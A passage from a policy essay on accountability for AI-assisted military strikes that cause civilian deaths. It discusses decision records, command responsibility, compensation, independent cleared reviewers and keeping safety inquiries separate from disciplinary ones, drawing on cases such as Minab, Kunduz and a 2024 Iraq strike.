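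In another case, the military couldn't say whether it had used AI. An American strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, during a night of attacks on more than 85 targets. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven had helped to identify targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said in one answer that there was "no indication" anyone had used AI in the targeting process, and in another that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described.

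Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that covered the technology used to choose the target. If each decision record included the software and version that proposed the target, the spokesperson could have looked up the answer, and a study like the one on Somalia could compare strikes with and without AI.

### What a record can support

Correction requires the least proof about individuals because it aims to find what goes wrong repeatedly. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a report by the research organisation CNA, used thousands of past incidents to identify the mechanisms behind civilian harm. One example is a pilot who attached information about a threat to the wrong location and fired on civilians and friendly troops. The Kunduz crew made much the same mistake. Comparable records let analysts see such patterns, and the AI incident-reporting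 programme proposed in Congress is meant to do the same.

Discipline requires proof that a particular person broke a rule, but a strike can go wrong without anyone breaking one. Africa Command announced that a strike near El Buur, Somalia, in April 2018 had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, then admitted a year later that a woman and a child had died (The Intercept, 2019). The military's investigation, which The Intercept (2023) published, found that the unit had followed standard procedures, and nobody was held to account. If that finding is right, the military needed to change its procedures.

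Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes if he knew of them, or had reason to know, and failed to prevent or punish them. Records can prove what he knew. If Hale's general received weekly figures showing that officers almost never checked the age of images, he couldn't easily claim ignorance later. Prosecutors would still need an underlying crime, and an honest mistake usually isn't one, so the phrase "beyond negligence" in the UN's finding on Minab is important.

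Compensation shouldn't have to wait for any of this, because a family needs to show only that the strike happened and harmed them, without having to show who was careless. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. It also made condolence payments after Kunduz. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence but, according to his brother, no money.

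Legislators can force disclosure by making reports mandatory. In a report that Congress requires, the Pentagon acknowledged more than 140 civilian deaths in two attacks in Yemen in 2025 (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). The House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would give its armed services committee the final report on Minab within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could postpone that deadline by not declaring the report complete. A fixed date, with an interim report if the work isn't finished, would be harder to avoid.

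Courts can demand records too, but usually not in a case like this. Iran says it has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. States are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts over military operations, and in American courts the US government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence.

### Blaming the last person to click

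A detailed record of approvals could make it easier to blame the wrong person. The approver's name, the time and the open warnings are in one file, while the decisions that made the mistake likely are scattered across budgets, contracts and staffing plans. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails.

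The Minab strike shows the danger. Someone presumably approved the target, and an investigator with a narrow record would go straight to that officer. But the officials described a database that lacked the analyst's warning, an order that shortened the planning, and cuts of roughly 90 per cent to the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams. Central Command's own team fell from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site.

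The best reply is to record those earlier decisions like approvals, with a name, a date and a reason. For Hale's building, that means recording who put the image date in a second tab, who accepted the partner's model without seeing its data, and who decided how many reviewers to put on the night shift. The staffing entry should include any warning that person received about the consequences. An investigator can then trace the decisions that led up to the final approval.

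But a report that blames 40 people may lead to consequences for none of them. Investigators can reduce this risk by asking, for each decision, whether a different choice would probably have prevented the harm and whether the person had good reason to see that. In Minab, it is uncertain whether the missing civilian-harm review would have caught the error. A superior's bad staffing decision also doesn't excuse an officer who ignored a warning.

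### Keeping secrets without hiding mistakes

The secrecy rules that protect informants and satellites also protect officials from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell why a particular record is withheld. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, though it counted at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first 11 months of 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

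A government can let independent reviewers with security clearances read the full record. They might be judges, or retired officers from another service working with software experts. They would publish their conclusions, name the failures they can describe safely, and state how much they had to leave out. They could confirm, for example, that the newest image was more than a year old without revealing which satellite took it.

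If the defence secretary can choose these reviewers, dismiss them and decide when they publish, he or she can delay their report as easily as an internal one. To make the reviewers more independent, legislators could appoint them for fixed terms and give them direct access to the records. The reviewers should also interview survivors, who know things that no military system recorded, such as whether a school was open that morning.

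Some victims, with good reason, won't trust any reviewer chosen by the attacking state. After Kunduz, MSF asked for an investigation by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under Additional Protocol I. The commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, which it never received. Cleared reviewers would still be better than an unpublished internal report.

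### When people write for the investigator

An officer who expects prosecutors to read her reasons may write to protect herself. She might copy the lawyer's phrases, leave out her doubts or settle difficult questions by telephone. Analysts might attach a warning to every target so that nobody can accuse them of missing one. The record would then be longer and less useful, and the approver could not tell which warnings mattered.

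Saving screens, times and sources automatically makes this harder, but only the officer can record her doubts. Leaders have to make it safer to write "I'm not sure about the partner's data" than to leave it out. They could treat a recorded doubt as evidence of care, and punish false or missing entries more severely than honest mistakes.

Protections are stronger in aviation. American pilots can report their own errors to a confidential system run by NASA, and a prompt report can spare them a penalty for an unintentional violation. The US military also keeps safety investigations of aircraft accidents separate from the legal investigations that can lead to punishment, and it promises witnesses in the safety investigations confidentiality so that they will speak freely.

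A force could divide its inquiries into strikes in the same way, but the protection has to be narrower because the victims are outsiders. Confidentiality should cover only what people tell the safety team after the strike. The decision record, including the screens, times, approvals and orders, would remain available to disciplinary investigators, cleared reviewers and courts. If confidentiality covered that record too, a commander could hide evidence of a crime by giving it to the safety team first.
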